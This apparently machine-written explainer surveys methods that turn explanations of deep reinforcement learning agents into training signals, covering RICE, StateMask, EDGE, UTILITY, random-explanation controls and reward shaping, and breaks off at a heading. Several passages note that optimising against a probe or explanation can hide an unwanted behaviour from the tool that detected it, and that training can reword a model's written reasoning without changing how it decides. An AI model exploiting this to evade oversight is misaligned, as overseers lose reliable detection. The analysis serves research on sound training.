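# Using explanations of a deep reinforcement learning agent to train it further

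## How an explanation can become a training signal

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward, and changes its behaviour to collect more reward. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network picks the actions. Such agents play Go and StarCraft II, steer simulated robots and, in the case of language models, write text. Nobody can tell from the network's weights why it picks one action over another, and the field of explainable reinforcement learning tries to explain these choices.

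*Explain to Gain* (Quintana-Amate, Stevens and colleagues, 2025) describes current methods for explaining reinforcement learning agents as aimed mainly at interpretability and user trust, and calls their use in guiding training under-explored. Using them to guide training creates a feedback loop, in which an explanation of an agent changes how that agent is trained further. This is appealing because a method that can locate a mistake should also help fix it. The risk is that training changes the explanation without correcting the mistake.

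### A drone that misses its goal

*UTILITY* (Liu and Zhu, 2025) describes a drone that has to fly from the lower-left corner of a square to a goal in the upper-right corner. The drone's state is its position, a pair of coordinates, and its action is the direction in which it moves next. The environment reward, meaning the score from the task itself, is 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else. An episode is one whole flight. The policy is the rule that turns each state into an action. Here the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts its weights.

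Training aims at the highest return, which is the sum of the rewards in an episode with later rewards counting for less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 is worth about 0.35 now if it is ten steps away and about 0.12 if it is twenty steps away, so a direct route to a reward is worth more than a detour.

Many algorithms reach a policy by way of another quantity, Q(s, a). This is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. One step from the goal, Q is high for the move that enters the goal and lower for the others. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, sets out in a single line, corrects its estimate of Q after every step:

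Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here s′ is the state the drone reaches, the maximum is taken over the actions available there, and α sets the size of the correction. The bracket is the difference between the old estimate and a slightly better-informed one. Value therefore spreads backwards from the goal one step at a time. If every estimate starts at zero and the drone never reaches the goal, the bracket is zero at every step and the agent learns nothing. Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly, making actions more likely if they turned out better than expected. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient method, limits how far a single update can move the policy.

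None of this guarantees the best policy. Liu and Zhu's trained drone settles on a path that misses the goal. Such a policy may be a local optimum, meaning that no small change raises the return, although a quite different policy would have a higher one. More training of the same sort then doesn't help. Starting again is a poor remedy when training takes a long time. *RICE* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024) mentions AlphaStar, a StarCraft II agent that took over a month to train. Researchers are therefore interested in finding out what the stuck policy gets wrong and training on that.

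### What an explanation looks like

Saulières reviews more than 250 papers and finds no consensus on how to classify them. One useful distinction is between policies that are readable by design, such as short decision trees, and post-hoc methods, which explain an opaque policy after training. Feedback loops mostly use post-hoc methods or similar ones, because the agent is already opaque.

One of the simplest explanations is a list of critical states, the moments in an episode that decided the final reward. One way to find them is to replace the agent's action at some moment with a random one and check how much the final reward changes. If it hardly changes, the moment was not critical. If there is a wall in the drone's square, the turn at the end of the wall is probably critical, while the straight stretch before it probably isn't.

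A saliency map shows how much each part of the agent's input affects its output. Suppose the drone steers by a camera image instead of coordinates. The simplest version described in *Look where you look! Saliency-guided Q-networks for generalization in visual Reinforcement Learning* (Bertoin, Zouitine and colleagues, 2022) takes the derivative of Q(s, a) with respect to each pixel. A large derivative means a small change in the pixel would change the estimate a lot. If the large values are all in the background, the agent may well have learned the wrong cue.

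Liu and Zhu's own explanation is a learned reward. They use inverse reinforcement learning to compute a reward function under which the drone's failed flights would be the best possible. They plot it as a heat map beside the true reward, and the two look very different. They concede that this comparison becomes unreadable when states have many dimensions. A computer can still use the learned reward then, so an explanation can remain a training signal even when people can't interpret it.

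Other methods try to give explanations in concepts that people have words for. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) lists among these decision trees, extracted rules and sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that break a model's internal activity into a long list of features, some with a recognisable meaning. A probe looks for one concept that the researcher chose beforehand. Researchers usually freeze the network, record its internal activations, and train a small classifier to predict a property from them, such as whether a statement is false (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026, *Probe with Participation Trophies*). Accurate predictions are hard to interpret, because the classifier was trained on the right answers and may have learned the property itself instead of finding it in the network. Mao and colleagues trace this doubt to Hewitt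 and Liang (2019) and think it matters more now.

Language models fit the drone's scheme with little adjustment. The state is the text so far, the action is the next word or piece of a word, and the policy is the model. Many of these models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a reader can take that text as an explanation. But the text is also a series of actions, produced by the same weights as the answer. Training can therefore change the wording directly without necessarily changing how the model arrives at its answer.

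Fidelity is how well an explanation matches what really drives the agent. The standard test scrambles the pixels, states or data that the explanation picks out and measures how far performance falls. Some explanations do well enough on this test to be useful to an attacker. A survey by Cheng and colleagues reports attacks that cut an agent's reward substantially by interfering at just 10% of its time steps, and these attacks work better when the explanation has higher fidelity. These methods can therefore find where an agent is easy to disturb, but improving the agent is harder because someone still has to find out what it should have done there.

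### From explaining solutions to refining agents

Explanation-based learning is older than deep reinforcement learning and used a different kind of explanation. It took one solved problem and used known rules to work out which other problems the same steps would solve. *Explanation-Based Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (Dietterich and Flann, 1997) illustrates this with calculus. A program integrates 5x² by moving the constant outside the integral and then applying the power rule. By working backwards through those two steps, it can infer that they solve every integral of kxⁿ with n ≠ −1 and store that as a general rule.

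Dietterich and Flann combined explanation-based learning with reinforcement learning because both methods pass information backwards from the goal. Reinforcement learning usually passes it one state at a time, as in the Q-learning update, while explanation-based learning passes it to whole regions of states at once. The combined algorithms outperformed either method alone on maze problems, and Dietterich and Flann also applied them to chess endgames. The explanations were of solutions to problems whose rules the program already had in full, rather than of an opaque network's behaviour.

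In the early 1990s, Mitchell and Thrun had already applied neural networks to explanation-based learning in *Explanation-Based Neural Network Learning for Robot Control*, where a simulated robot learned the action-value function Q. After each episode, the robot reconstructed the episode using networks that predicted the effects of its actions. It then computed the slope of the final reward with respect to each earlier state, and trained Q to match these slopes as well as the rewards. Bad predictions give misleading slopes, so Mitchell and Thrun weighted each explanation by how accurately it had reproduced the episode. With this weighting, the robot learned about as well from the worst explanations as it did without any.

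Recent work starts from an already trained agent, and the survey by Cheng, Yu and Xing describes how research moved from explaining such agents to refining them. According to the survey, Guo and colleagues in 2021 identified the crucial steps in games that an agent had lost and tried random actions at those steps. When an action turned a loss into a win, they stored it in a look-up table for the agent to consult during play. Later methods returned the agent to the crucial states and resumed training from there.

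### Where an explanation can enter training

The entry point matters because it fixes what the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the network's weights, is able to change.

Choosing where episodes start is the mildest intervention. The drone normally starts in its corner, but a method like RICE starts some episodes from states that the explanation marks as critical. The optimiser still changes only the policy, using the environment reward (plus, in RICE, a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states). A bad explanation makes the agent waste practice on the wrong states, but the agent gets no reward for making a state look critical.

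Many agents store past steps in a buffer and train on samples from it, and an explanation can also influence which steps are sampled. *Explanation-Aware Experience Replay in Rule-Dense Environments* (2021) proposes grouping the stored steps by the rule that explains each one's reward, such as a traffic regulation and its exceptions. These rules explain the environment, not the agent. Influence functions, which estimate how much a single training example shaped a policy, could in principle guide sampling with explanations of the agent, though the survey reports that they perform poorly on large language models. In either case, the stored steps keep their original rewards from the environment.

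An explanation can become a training signal when it enters the loss, which the optimiser minimises. SGQN, by Bertoin and colleagues, adds a penalty if Q changes when all but the most salient pixels are removed. The environment reward still trains Q through the ordinary part of the loss. But the saliency map is computed from the same weights that the optimiser is adjusting, so training changes both the agent and its explanation. A cleaner map might mean that the agent relies on better cues, or only that the network now produces cleaner maps.

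When an explanation is part of the reward, the agent is rewarded for whatever the explanation method measures. How much this matters depends on what else is used to judge the policy. Liu and Zhu reshape the drone's reward using the gap between the true and learned rewards, but they select the reshaping based on how much true reward the resulting policy collects from the environment. If a language model's only reward is a probe's score, there is no such check, and any text that scores well counts as a success.

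A person can also read the explanation and correct the agent. In work by van Waveren and colleagues, described in the survey, people who need not be experts point out what the agent should have done at a failure and what it should never do, and the agent retrains with those corrections. The optimiser then changes the policy at the steps the person picked. That person now decides what counts as a mistake, and nobody checks the decision against the environment reward unless they measure the agent's score afterwards.

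According to Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, a measure may stop being reliable once it becomes a target. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) compare this to exams, which track a student's knowledge until the incentive to score well is strong enough to make cheating worthwhile. They trained agents on proxies, rewards that only partly agree with the true one, in small artificial environments such as grids and random mazes of states. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward first rose and then fell as the agent pursued the proxy harder, so the effect was common but far from universal, at least in these toy settings. These experiments measured harm to the task. Optimising an explanation can also lead to evasion, which the task score may not show. The agent keeps an unwanted behaviour, but the tool that used to detect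 it no longer does.

### The random-explanation control

If an agent scores higher after training with an explanation, the explanation may be the cause, but so may the extra training, which may have used new starting points or a penalty that happens to curb overfitting. The random-explanation control separates these possible causes. The experimenter repeats the procedure with a random or shuffled explanation, for example by starting the drone's episodes at arbitrary points along its old path. Any gain that remains does not depend on what the explanation contained. Without this comparison, a higher score shows that the whole procedure helped, but not which part did.

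The clearest case comes from outside reinforcement learning, from networks that answer questions about images. Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Taking a HINT*, trained such networks to rely on the parts of an image that people had found relevant, and accuracy rose on a test that penalises guessing from the question alone. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, repeated the training with useless maps:

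| Training | Test accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| No maps | 40.1% |
| Human attention maps | 48.2% |
| Inverted maps (irrelevant regions) | 48.0% |
| Random maps | 48.1% |
| No maps, plus a penalty pushing all answers towards zero | up to 48.9% |

The differences among the three kinds of map were not statistically significant. Shrestha and colleagues conclude that the procedure worked by lowering the network's accuracy on its training data (from 84.0% to 73.9% with the human maps), which made it less prone to guess from the wording of the question. Networks trained on the human maps relied on relevant regions more often than the other versions did, but only about 30% of their correct answers depended on a relevant region, and they were no more accurate.

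*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematical language model, with randomly assigned rewards. The model's score on a standard test rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 with correct rewards. A 20-point gain from training this model with a probe-based reward would therefore not show that the probe was useful. Random rewards often produced no gain in models from other families, such as Llama 3.

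Researchers still disagree about why random rewards help. Shao and colleagues suggest that a detail of the training algorithm amplifies whatever the model already tends to do. In the Qwen models, one such habit was reasoning in computer code, which rose from 65% of answers to over 90%. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) instead attributes the gains to memory, arguing that the test material had already appeared in the model's training data and that the new training brought out stored answers. Memory can't explain all the gains, because Mao and colleagues also found gains on newly generated problems. They consider the starting model more important. In one experiment, they took two versions of the language model OLMo 2, saved shortly before and shortly after a change in its original training data, and trained both on the same texts with the same random rewards. With texts from the later version,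 the earlier version gained an average of 2.9 points over sixteen runs and the later version gained 13.7, though individual runs varied enormously.

The random version of an experiment has to start from the same model as the explanation-guided version, and each needs more than one run. Even a clear win over random is fairly weak evidence that the explanations are useful, since a simple rule of thumb, such as starting the drone near the end of its failed path, might have won too. Many experiments omit the comparison with random. RICE included it, and on one of its simulated robots, random starting states produced most of the gain.

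## Restarting training at decisive moments (RICE)

RICE starts some training episodes from critical states. It grew out of two earlier methods, EDGE and StateMask, and Xian Wu and Xinyu Xing worked on all three. StateMask and then RICE each changed how critical states are found and used.

### Predicting the final reward

*EDGE* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2021) treats the search for critical states as a prediction problem. It uses many recorded episodes of a trained agent to fit a second model, which predicts the final reward from the course of an episode. A recurrent network, which processes a sequence step by step, turns each step into a list of numbers. A Gaussian process, a statistical model of how data points vary together, then captures which steps and which episodes resemble each other. Finally, a linear regression predicts the reward, and its weights serve as the explanation, since a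 step with a large weight has a large influence on the prediction. EDGE needs only the agent's states, actions and rewards, so it works without access to the agent's internals. In the basic version, the weights are the same for every episode, so they rank step numbers across all episodes rather than moments in a particular episode.

Guo and colleagues also introduced the fidelity score that the later papers use. They replay an episode up to the start of the longest unbroken run of critical steps, make the agent act randomly for the length of that run, and then let it finish the game normally. In the version that StateMask and RICE use, where higher is better, the score is:

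fidelity = log(d / d_max) − log(l / L)

Here d is the change in the final reward, d_max the largest possible change, l the number of randomised steps and L the length of the episode. The score is high when randomising a short stretch has a large effect on the reward. Suppose an explanation marks a tenth of an episode as critical. If random actions there change the reward by half of d_max, the score is log(0.5 / 0.1), or about 1.6. If they change it by only a tenth of d_max, the score is 0.

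In the EDGE experiments, the agent was much easier to disturb than to improve. When Guo and colleagues made a Pong agent act randomly at the thirty steps EDGE ranked highest, its win rate fell by 65 percentage points. Repairing the agent with their look-up table raised its win rate by only 2.8 points. In two contests between simulated humanoid robots, the repair added 2.9 and 1.2 points. Even these gains may not be robust. In *StateMask*, Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023) tried the same kind of repair on the two robot contests, and EDGE's explanations produced no gain in either. The best of the other explanation methods added 0.75 points in one contest and nothing in the other. A look-up table helps only if the agent meets a state almost identical to a stored one, which may be rare when states are continuous.

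EDGE also depends on the episodes it learned from. Cheng and colleagues point out in their survey that such methods have trouble judging states missing from those episodes. The same limitation applies to Yu, Guo and colleagues' *AIRS*, which scores the steps of a single episode, and to *Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos* (2023), which predicts returns from video recordings. StateMask avoids this limitation by experimenting on the agent while it plays.

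### The mask network

In Pong, the agent can move its paddle almost anywhere while the ball is flying towards the opponent, but when the ball comes back, a random move will probably lose the point. To find the steps where the action matters, StateMask trains a second network, the mask, to randomise as many of the agent's actions as it can without changing the final reward. The critical steps are the ones where the mask keeps the agent's own action.

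RICE trains its mask as follows:

1. The agent, whose weights stay frozen, proposes an action for the current state.
2. The mask network receives the same state and outputs 0 or 1.
3. If the output is 0, the simulator carries out the agent's action. If it is 1, the simulator carries out a random action.
4. The mask receives the environment reward for that step, plus a small bonus α if it chose the random action.
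5. After a batch of steps, PPO adjusts the mask's weights so that it collects more reward and bonus.

Without the bonus, the mask could learn never to intervene. The bonus makes training favour randomising the action at every step where this loses less reward than the bonus adds. After training, a state's importance is the probability that the mask outputs 0 in that state.

The original StateMask minimises the absolute difference between the masked agent's return and the original agent's return, so it penalises a mask that makes the agent play better just as it does one that makes it play worse. RICE simplifies this objective by dropping the absolute value and maximising the masked agent's return. According to Cheng and colleagues, this cuts the mask's training time by 16.8% on average. They justify the change by proving that masking cannot improve the agent if, in every state, a random action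 is on average no better than following the agent's policy.

That assumption is odd for an agent that needs repair. In a state where the agent reliably blunders, a random action is probably an improvement. Randomising there would then raise the mask's return, and the explanation would mark the agent's worst mistake as unimportant. Cheng and colleagues had already tested a return-maximising mask in the StateMask paper, on four weak agents, most of them only half-trained. The masked agents outperformed the originals, and the explanations had poor fidelity. In the board game Breakthrough, the masked agent's return differed from the original's by 29%, compared with 13% for the standard StateMask.

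In the RICE experiments, however, the simplified mask had about the same fidelity as StateMask on all eight tasks, and restarting from either mask's critical states led to almost the same final scores. Those agents were already fairly competent. I would worry more about using the simplified mask on a bad agent, where finding mistakes matters most.

### Restarting from a mixture of states

StateMask improved on the look-up table with a repair that replays an episode up to the start of the critical stretch and trains the agent from there to the end of the game. For well-trained agents the gains were small, between 0.5 and 2.4 percentage points in Pong, Connect 4, a card game and one of the robot contests. Half-trained agents improved much more, but not always because of the explanation. In Breakthrough, the choice of explanation method hardly mattered, as the win rate rose by 69.0 points with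 StateMask and by 65.8 to 68.8 points with three rival methods. It did matter in Pong, where gains ranged from 5.4 to 13.6 points.

Cheng and colleagues found that training only from critical states made an agent overfit to the second half of its task. The agent alters malicious programs until a detector misses them (researchers use such agents to test detectors). It originally succeeded in 33.8% of attempts. After training only from critical states, it succeeded in 50.8% of attempts that began at critical states, but only 36.2% of attempts that began normally. Continuing the old training would have brought it to 38.8%. The agent no longer practised the opening moves, and because one network controls the whole episode, training on late states can also change what the agent does in early ones.

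RICE therefore mixes the two kinds of start. Before each training episode, the program draws a random number. With probability p, it runs the old policy through an episode, uses the mask to find the most important state, and sets the simulator to that state. Otherwise the episode starts normally. The resulting distribution of starting states is:

μ(s) = β d(s) + (1 − β) ρ(s)

Here ρ(s) is the probability that a normal episode starts in state s, d(s) is the probability that the critical-state procedure supplies s, and β is the weight of the critical states. In practice, p controls this weight. Values of p around 0.25 or 0.5 generally worked best, while 0 and 1 did worse.

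A new starting point may not be enough if the agent keeps repeating its old actions, so RICE adds an exploration bonus called random network distillation. One network, f, has random weights that never change. A second network, f̂, learns to predict the first one's output in the states that the agent visits. Its predictions are poor in unfamiliar states and improve with each visit, so the prediction error can serve as a measure of novelty:

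R′ = R + λ |f(s′) − f̂(s′)|²

R is the environment reward, s′ is the state the agent has just reached, and λ sets the size of the bonus. As the agent becomes familiar with its environment, the bonus shrinks towards zero, and the environment reward again becomes the main training signal. In the malware task, mixing the starting states raised the success rate to 58.4%, and adding the bonus raised it to 68.2%.

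RICE requires a simulator that can return to any earlier state. A physical robot, for example, can't jump back to the middle of a fall. For such cases, Cheng and colleagues suggest training a separate policy to steer the agent to the critical state, but all their experiments use simulators.

### What the theory guarantees

Cheng and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the refined policy can fall short of the best possible policy. The shortfall is at most proportional to

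ε / (1 − γ)² × the largest value of [d*(s) / d(s)]

where ε measures how much the refined policy could still gain by changing single actions, γ is the discount factor, and d*(s) is how often the best policy visits state s. The ratio measures coverage. If the best policy spends 10% of its time in a state that makes up only 1% of the critical states, the largest ratio is at least 10. With γ = 0.99, the factor 1 / (1 − γ)² is 10,000, so the bound is far too loose to predict an actual score.

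RICE uses the bound to compare critical states with random ones. It argues that picking states by importance is equivalent to sampling them from a somewhat better policy than the old one, and that a better policy covers the best policy's states at least as well. Critical states would then have a smaller ratio, and so a tighter bound, than random states from the old policy's episodes.

The second step is an assumption, and Cheng and colleagues check it only for a world with two states. It can fail in larger ones. Suppose the drone's square also contains a small reward close to the start. A policy that always flies straight to the small reward can earn more than one that wanders, but only the wandering policy sometimes passes through the states on the way to the real goal, so the better policy has worse coverage. Even where the assumption holds, a tighter upper limit on the shortfall doesn't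 guarantee a smaller shortfall. The case for using explanations therefore rests mainly on the experiments.

RICE depends most on the old policy already visiting the states that the best policy visits, even if it acts badly there. For example, RICE can help a driving agent that reaches the right junction but then turns the wrong way. But RICE takes its critical states from the old policy's episodes, so it can't restart from a place the agent has never been.

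Cheng and colleagues illustrate this with Mountain Car, a standard problem in which a weak car must rock back and forth in a valley until it is fast enough to climb out. After a million training steps, their agent was still stuck near its starting point, so the mask could only rank states near the bottom of the valley. None of these was a useful place to restart, and the exploration bonus was the only part of RICE that could still help.

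### How much of the gain comes from the explanation

The main experiments cover four simulated robots (Hopper, Walker2d, Reacher and HalfCheetah) and four applied tasks. In selfish mining, the agent decides when to withhold the cryptocurrency blocks it has mined from other miners. The other three are defending a computer network, driving a car through traffic, and the malware task. RICE reached the highest average score in all eight. The alternatives were further PPO training at a lower learning rate, StateMask's approach of restarting only from critical states, and Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning, in which the old policy plays the first part of an episode before a new policy takes over. StateMask's restarts left the agent performing worse than before in driving and network defence.

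Cheng and colleagues also ran RICE with starting states picked at random from the old policy's episodes. This makes it possible to calculate how much of the gain depends on the explanation:

explanation's share = (RICE − RICE with random states) / (RICE − score before)

| Task | Before | More PPO training | RICE with random states | RICE | Explanation's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
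| Hopper | 3,559 | 3,639 | 3,649 | 3,664 | 14% |
| Walker2d | 3,769 | 3,966 | 3,970 | 3,983 | 6% |
| Reacher | −5.79 | −3.04 | −3.11 | −2.66 | 14% |
| HalfCheetah | 2,024 | 2,133 | 2,132 | 2,139 | 6% |
| Selfish mining | 14.4 | 14.9 | 15.1 | 16.6 | 67% |
| Network defence | −23.6 | −23.6 | −25.9 | −20.0 | over 100% |
| Driving | 10.3 | 13.4 | 11.7 | 17.0 | 79% |
| Malware (% success) | 42.2 | 49.3 | 48.6 | 57.5 | 58% |

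For the robots, the explanation contributes very little. Hopper gains 105 points, and 90 of them remain when the starting states are random. The other 15 are fewer than the standard deviation of either result (21 with the mask and 39 with random states), so they could easily be noise. In the applied tasks, most of the gain disappears without the explanation. In network defence, random restarts made the agent worse than before, which is why the share exceeds 100%.

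The driving result is more reliable than the malware result. In driving, the scores for critical and random states differ by about three times the standard deviation of either score. In the malware task, they differ by only about one standard deviation, so the 58% figure is rough.

Restarting from random states is also not always the strongest baseline. In five of the eight tasks, ordinary further training did better than RICE with random states. In the driving task, RICE's advantage is 54% of the gain when measured against ordinary training, compared with 79% when measured against random states. That is still substantial, but part of the explanation's benefit in these tasks comes from offsetting the harm that badly chosen restarts cause.

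The difference between the two groups of tasks probably has to do with how their rewards arrive. A running robot repeats the same movement and earns reward at every step, so restarting at one point in its stride is about as useful as restarting at another. In traffic, a single decision can determine the outcome. In one driving episode that Cheng and colleagues show, the car hits another vehicle, and the mask assigns the most importance to an earlier lane change that put the car in that vehicle's path. After refinement, the car takes a different route and avoids the collision. Restarting from critical states also works better than restarting from random ones in versions of three robot tasks that give reward only after the robot has travelled a certain distance. However, Liu and Zhu later found RICE weaker on tasks with delayed rewards.

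Better explanations seemed to produce slightly better agents. On all four robots, restarting from random states gave the worst results, and integrated gradients (a general-purpose attribution method), AIRS and RICE's own mask gave progressively better ones. The differences are small, but the consistent order is some evidence that the content of the explanation matters. Cheng and colleagues made this comparison only on the robots, where the choice of starting states matters least.

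The largest improvement in the malware task came from a person reading the explanation. The agent often compressed the same file several times in a row. The mask gave the first compression high importance and the repeats almost none, yet the environment rewarded them all about equally. This led Cheng and colleagues to a flaw in the reward function, which compared each altered file with the original instead of the previous version. RICE could not have fixed this flaw by restarting, because it takes the environment's reward as given. The researchers corrected the flaw, tripled the intermediate rewards, and trained an agent with the new reward. It succeeded in 72.0% of attempts, compared with 57.5% for the agent that RICE had refined under the old reward.

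### Critical states with nothing left to teach

A state can be critical even if the agent already handles it perfectly. In Pong, a random action just before the ball reaches the paddle would lose the point, so the mask will keep marking that moment as critical and RICE will keep restarting from it, even though a good agent returns the ball almost every time. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest filtering critical states by whether the policy has stopped changing there, or by the size of the temporal-difference error (the bracketed term in the Q-learning update). A large error means that the agent's estimate of the state's value is still wrong, so it probably has more to learn there.

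Masks can also miss important states. The StateMask paper mentions episodes in which a good decision and a bad one cancel each other out. Randomising both may leave the final reward unchanged, so the mask may treat both as unimportant, even though further training should correct the bad one.

A 2025 successor, *MAGIC-MASK*, addresses other weaknesses of StateMask, which needs a lot of computation, explores too little and doesn't support several agents acting together. Its agents share information about masked states with each other. This could reduce the computation needed to find critical states, but it doesn't by itself distinguish states where an agent can still improve from states it has already mastered.

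### Giving a new agent the decisive moments

An earlier study, *Generating Explanations from Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Episodic Memory* (Blakeman and Mareschal, 2022), used decisive moments to teach new agents instead of refining old ones. The study used an agent that combines a neural network with a small memory, loosely modelled on the hippocampus, which stores states whose value the network estimates badly. The agent relies mostly on the memory when it is close to a stored state, and mostly on the network otherwise.

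After training, the agent performs the task once more while the program records which memories the agent uses. The explanation is a short list of the memories that outweighed the network, each with an action and an estimated value. A new agent receives this list before it starts learning. Whenever it comes close enough to a listed state, it takes the listed action and adopts the listed value. This intervenes much more strongly than RICE, which puts the agent in a critical state but lets it learn what to do there.

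In two small grid worlds, new agents given the list solved the task in about 250 episodes, while the original agents had trained for 1,000. The list came from the best of twelve original agents, so the new agents also benefited from that agent's luck. Agents in a control group received a "shuffled" explanation, a random selection of the memories the same expert had used, with as many entries as the real list. They learned almost as well as the agents with the real explanation, and much faster than those with none. Most of the benefit in the grid worlds therefore came from receiving some of the expert's memories, and it mattered fairly little which ones.

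On Mountain Car, the shuffled explanation did substantially worse than the real one. Blakeman and Mareschal attribute this to the larger, continuous range of states, which a few random memories can't cover. Similarly, in RICE the choice of states made little difference in some tasks and a great deal in others. The shuffled explanation is still a fairly generous control, because every entry contains an expert's action and value. A list of arbitrary states and actions would presumably have done worse.

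In the grid worlds, Blakeman and Mareschal also took explanations from the best agent at earlier stages of its training. New agents still learned quickly from these, but usually reached a lower final score, apparently because the half-trained agent's explanations kept them from finding better solutions. This is less likely with RICE, because it doesn't require the agent to repeat the old actions.

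### Choosing which experience to replay

Restarting gives an agent new experience at critical moments. Explanations can also help choose among the experience it already has, without a simulator that can return to an earlier state. *ERCI* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2025) searches the recorded time series for patterns, called causal factors, and uses the causal relations among them to choose which stored steps the agent trains on. It builds on *CIER* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2024), which also applied causal inference to the order of events in an agent's experience.

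Wang and colleagues report that ERCI outperformed other leading methods by 15% on average, across several environments and learning algorithms. That comparison tests the whole procedure, so only a control with random explanations could isolate what the causal factors contribute. ERCI's factors also describe regularities in the recorded data, while a StateMask explanation comes from intervening in the agent's behaviour and measuring the effect on its reward. Replaying well-chosen data may speed up learning with either kind of explanation, but it can't show the agent what would have happened if it had acted differently at the decisive moment.

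## Reshaping the reward from an agent's mistakes (UTILITY)

A state can be critical to the outcome even if the agent already handles it well. UTILITY, Liu and Zhu's method, instead searches for actions that were worse than the alternatives and changes the reward to discourage them during retraining. It needs recorded episodes of the agent and an environment to experiment in, but no access to the agent's network.

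### A reward that fits the failure

Researchers often use inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour, to identify what a human expert is aiming for. Liu and Zhu apply it to an agent that fails. If the drone always ends up hovering at the right-hand edge of its square, well below the goal, the algorithm will probably return a reward r̂ with high values at that edge. It also returns a policy that imitates the agent, which UTILITY uses to estimate how the agent would continue from any state.

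The high-level explanation is the difference r − r̂ between the environment reward and the inferred one, with r̂ rescaled to match r. It would be positive at the goal and negative at the edge. Liu and Zhu say that it measures the agent's misunderstanding of the true reward. That is a strong interpretation. The agent may have failed simply because it never found the goal, and nothing in the method shows that its network contains anything like r̂.

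The inferred reward isn't unique either. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, point out that several rewards often fit the same behaviour equally well, even with unlimited data. Liu and Zhu's algorithm finds one that makes the recorded actions likely. So r̂ is one possible description of the failure, and another algorithm might return a different one.

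### Scoring single actions

People can't read r̂ when states have many dimensions, so Liu and Zhu add a low-level explanation, a list of "misleading" actions. Each action a that the agent took in state s gets a score:

l(s, a) = max Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a)

The maximum is over all the actions available in s, and Q is calculated for the true reward and the agent's old policy. Suppose the drone can move in three directions from some state, and γ = 0.9:

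| Move | What happens under the old policy afterwards | Q | l |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right | Reward arrives after two more steps | 0.81 | 0 |
| Up | Reward arrives after six more steps | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| Left | The drone never reaches the goal | 0 | 0.81 |

The drone's action scores 0.28 if it went up and 0.81 if it went left, so going left ranks as the worse mistake. UTILITY keeps the K actions with the highest scores (K = 5 in Liu and Zhu's drone example). A Pong agent that returns the ball correctly would score zero even at a critical moment, so the list leaves out states that the agent has already mastered.

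Liu and Zhu justify the score by proving that a policy is optimal if every action it might choose, in every state, has l = 0. But UTILITY computes l only for recorded actions. If the drone's old policy would miss the goal after any single change to its path, then Q and l are both zero for every move along that path. The list would be empty even though the drone never succeeds. So the score may miss mistakes that the agent can fix only by making several changes together.

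UTILITY estimates the Q values by running the imitating policy many times from sampled states and actions, averaging the returns, and fitting a neural network to the averages. The maximum can therefore depend on actions that the imitating policy rarely tries, for which the network has little training data.

### Putting both explanations into training

The high-level explanation changes the reward:

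r_θ(s, a) = r(s, a) + θ(s, a) × [r(s, a) − r̂(s, a)]

Here θ is a learned function that gives the difference a positive or negative weight in each situation. At the edge where the drone hovers, r might be 0 and r̂ might be 0.8. With θ = 0.5, the drone receives a reward of −0.4 for being there.

The low-level explanation serves as a constraint. Each misleading action has a cost, and the policy has to keep its expected total cost within a budget b. With b = 0, the policy has to avoid all misleading actions.

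Fixing θ in advance would be risky. The first half of the drone's failed flight may have been perfectly good, but inverse reinforcement learning sees only the behaviour and may assign a high r̂ to the whole path. A constant θ = 0.5 would then penalise the good half as well. UTILITY therefore learns θ by solving a problem with two levels:

- The lower level finds the policy that earns the most shaped reward r_θ within the cost budget, plus a bonus for keeping its actions varied.
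- The outer level changes θ so that the resulting policy earns more of the true reward r.

The algorithm has three nested loops. The innermost loop improves the policy. The middle loop adjusts the penalty for misleading actions, raising it when the policy exceeds its limit on them and lowering it when the policy is below that limit. The outermost loop estimates how a small change in θ would alter the policy's actions, checks whether the new actions have a higher true Q, and moves θ accordingly. Each loop starts from the previous solution to save time. The drone example took 200 outer iterations.

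The outer level keeps a value of θ only if it leads to more true reward, so the environment's true reward still determines what counts as success, and the agent gains nothing in the end from looking different from r̂. UTILITY also computes r̂ and the list of misleading actions once, before retraining, so the agent can't alter the explanation while it trains, but the list doesn't cover any new mistakes the agent picks up during retraining. Liu and Zhu suggest repeating the whole procedure on the improved agent, though they test only one round.

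Two-level reward shaping is older than UTILITY. *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) uses almost the same formula, r + z(s, a) f(s, a), where a person supplies the extra reward f and the outer level learns the weight z. UTILITY replaces f with r − r̂. *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that, in any such scheme, all policies that maximise the shaped reward must earn the same true reward, since otherwise the outer level has no definite score to improve. Liu and Zhu prove that their bonus for varied actions leaves only one best policy, which satisfies this condition.

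Hu and colleagues also tested the outer level with misleading extra rewards. Their agent had to balance a pole on a moving cart. When the extra reward penalised it for straightening the pole, the outer level learned negative weights, which turned the penalty into a reward. When the agent could choose between two pushes, two of their three algorithms kept the pole up longer than an agent trained without any extra reward. The outer level didn't fully cancel random extra rewards. With these, all three algorithms reached about 150 steps out of 200, compared with about 170 for the agent without extra rewards.

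### Shaping that keeps the best policy

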